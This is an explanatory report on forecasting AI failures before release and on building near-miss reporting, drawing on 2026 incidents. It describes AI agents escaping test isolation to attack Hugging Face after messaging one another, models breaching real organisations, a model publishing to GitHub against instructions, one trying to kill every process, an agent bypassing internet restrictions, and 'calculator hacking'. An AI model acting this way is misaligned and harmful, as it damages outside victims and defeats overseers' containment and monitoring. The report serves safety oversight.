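OpenAI has tried a more direct way to predict the rates of less rare failures before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a kind of cheating that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", which was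 21 times as common as predicted. On average, the predictions for that model were no better than assuming that the rates would not change, though they did better for behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

The simulation could reliably detect new behaviours only if they occurred at least about once in 33,000 conversations. It therefore complements the extreme-value forecasts, which cover rarer failures but rely on stronger assumptions. Williams and colleagues also found it hard to simulate agents realistically, because the result of an agent's action depends on the state of outside systems.

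### The break-ins of 2026

Agents caused the year's most important precursors. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

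This was itself an incident, but a precursor analyst would also ask which safeguards remained to prevent something worse. The barriers separating the agents from each other and the test from the outside world had failed. OpenAI didn't identify its agents' role until a week after the attack had ended. One remaining safeguard was the victim's own ability to notice an intruder.

The agents' aims probably limited the damage too. METR judged that their main aim was to understand how the test would score them. An analyst shouldn't count these aims as a safeguard, because nobody designed them and the next group of agents may have different ones.

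The messages between agents were also a shared cause, so probabilities can't be multiplied as if the agents acted independently. If each of 1,200 isolated agents had an independent 1% chance of joining an attack, about 12 would join. Once they can persuade or help one another, hundreds may join, and a safety estimate based on testing one agent at a time no longer applies.

Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that software released by one of the models ran on 15 systems. The tests went back to April, so more than three months may have passed between the earliest breach and the disclosure. Anthropic could have discovered the breach before it told the public, so any record needs separate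 dates for discovery and disclosure. The misconfiguration also matters because the same mistake in setting up tests can expose many organisations at once.

No published trend in incidents had pointed to these events. The Loss of Control Observatory's count, which relies on users' posts, had been unusually low in June. Such posts rarely show what happens inside a company's tests. Trends in models' abilities were more informative. The AI Security Institute had already shown that models could complete long attacks on simulated networks, though it had not measured how likely they were to attack a real one without being asked.

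The closest warning was a single event, in which OpenAI's long-running model published its results on GitHub after the company had told it to use only Slack. The harm was small, but the model had crossed the boundary between a test and the outside world, and that boundary failed again at Hugging Face. The connection is easier to see now than it would have been at the time, when OpenAI had many other minor failures to consider.

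### Responding to severity instead of number

A monitoring team that waits for the number of incidents to rise will respond late to a single serious near miss. It could instead base its response on how close an event came to catastrophe, and fully investigate even one serious near miss when the total number of incidents is falling.

Learning from near misses requires rating an event by what could have happened. For example, one of OpenAI's models tried to end every process it could, but the command timed out. A precursor analyst would ask whether anything else would have stopped it.

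In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed a restriction on internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). In an incident count, this is one more minor event, but it is much more serious as a precursor because it happened after OpenAI had tightened its controls in response to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI stopped the affected run and paused much of its other work with its most capable models.

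The drawback of this approach is false alarms. Suppose a developer reviews 1,000 unusual agent actions a year, of which five are serious precursors. If its staff recognise 90% of the precursors and wrongly escalate 5% of the other actions, they will escalate about 54 cases, of which only four or five will be serious precursors. If every escalation stopped all testing for two days, the developer would lose about 108 days of testing a year, and staff would soon be under pressure to escalate less.

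A developer can reduce the disruption by matching its first response to the evidence it has. It could stop the agents involved at once, which disrupts little and is easy to reverse, and stop other work only after a reviewer confirms the danger. But the review has to be fast. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, so a committee that met weekly could have missed it.

Near-miss counts are still useful. If a safeguard catches twice as many minor failures per 1,000 sessions this month as last month, engineers should find out why before one gets through.

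### What a near-miss system would need to collect

Precursor analysis needs more than a short description of what went wrong, because the analyst has to reconstruct which safeguards acted and what would have happened without them. Sidhu and colleagues recommend preserving both the technical record, such as an agent's actions and permissions, and the organisational record, such as who approved a change. Their recommendation and the needs of the calculation suggest that a record should include at least the following.

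| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| When the failure began, when someone noticed and when it stopped | Measuring how long discovery takes |
| Which safeguards worked, failed or never came into play | Estimating the chance of a worse outcome |
| Data, software or staff that the safeguards share | Finding shared causes |
| The agent's task, permissions and any recent changes to them | Separating disobedience from a faulty set-up |
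| The model and software versions | Judging whether the case still applies after an update |
| The number of sessions or tasks in the same period | Turning cases into a rate |

The second row would slowly fill the gap that Ziosi and colleagues describe, because every near miss is a real test of some safeguard. If a monitor stopped 45 out of 50 dangerous actions and later safeguards caught the other five, the developer could estimate that the monitor misses about 10% of dangerous actions. That estimate would be too low if other dangerous actions got past every safeguard unnoticed.

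Much of this information is hard to keep. Sidhu and colleagues note that the evidence of a failure may be spread across several companies, such as the model's developer, a cloud provider and the business that built the product. Agents' records of their own work may not be good enough for investigators to trace a decision through a group of agents. Detailed logs also contain users' private data. Many organisations currently collect far less than this. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

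Companies also have good reasons not to report near misses. Reports can lead to enforcement, make a careful company look worse than a careless one, or show attackers which safeguard is weak. Williams and Scurrell argue that such commercial pressures, together with high legal thresholds, make the published incident counts severe underestimates, but they offer no data on the size of the effect.

All nuclear operators report to the same regulator, and the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page links to a public database of every precursor since the programme began. An operator has less to fear from appearing in the database because its competitors appear there too. AI companies have no such arrangement, and a near miss usually leaves no victim who could report it. Hugging Face could disclose the July attack because it was the target. If OpenAI's own controls had stopped the agents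 at the last moment, only OpenAI could have disclosed the near miss.
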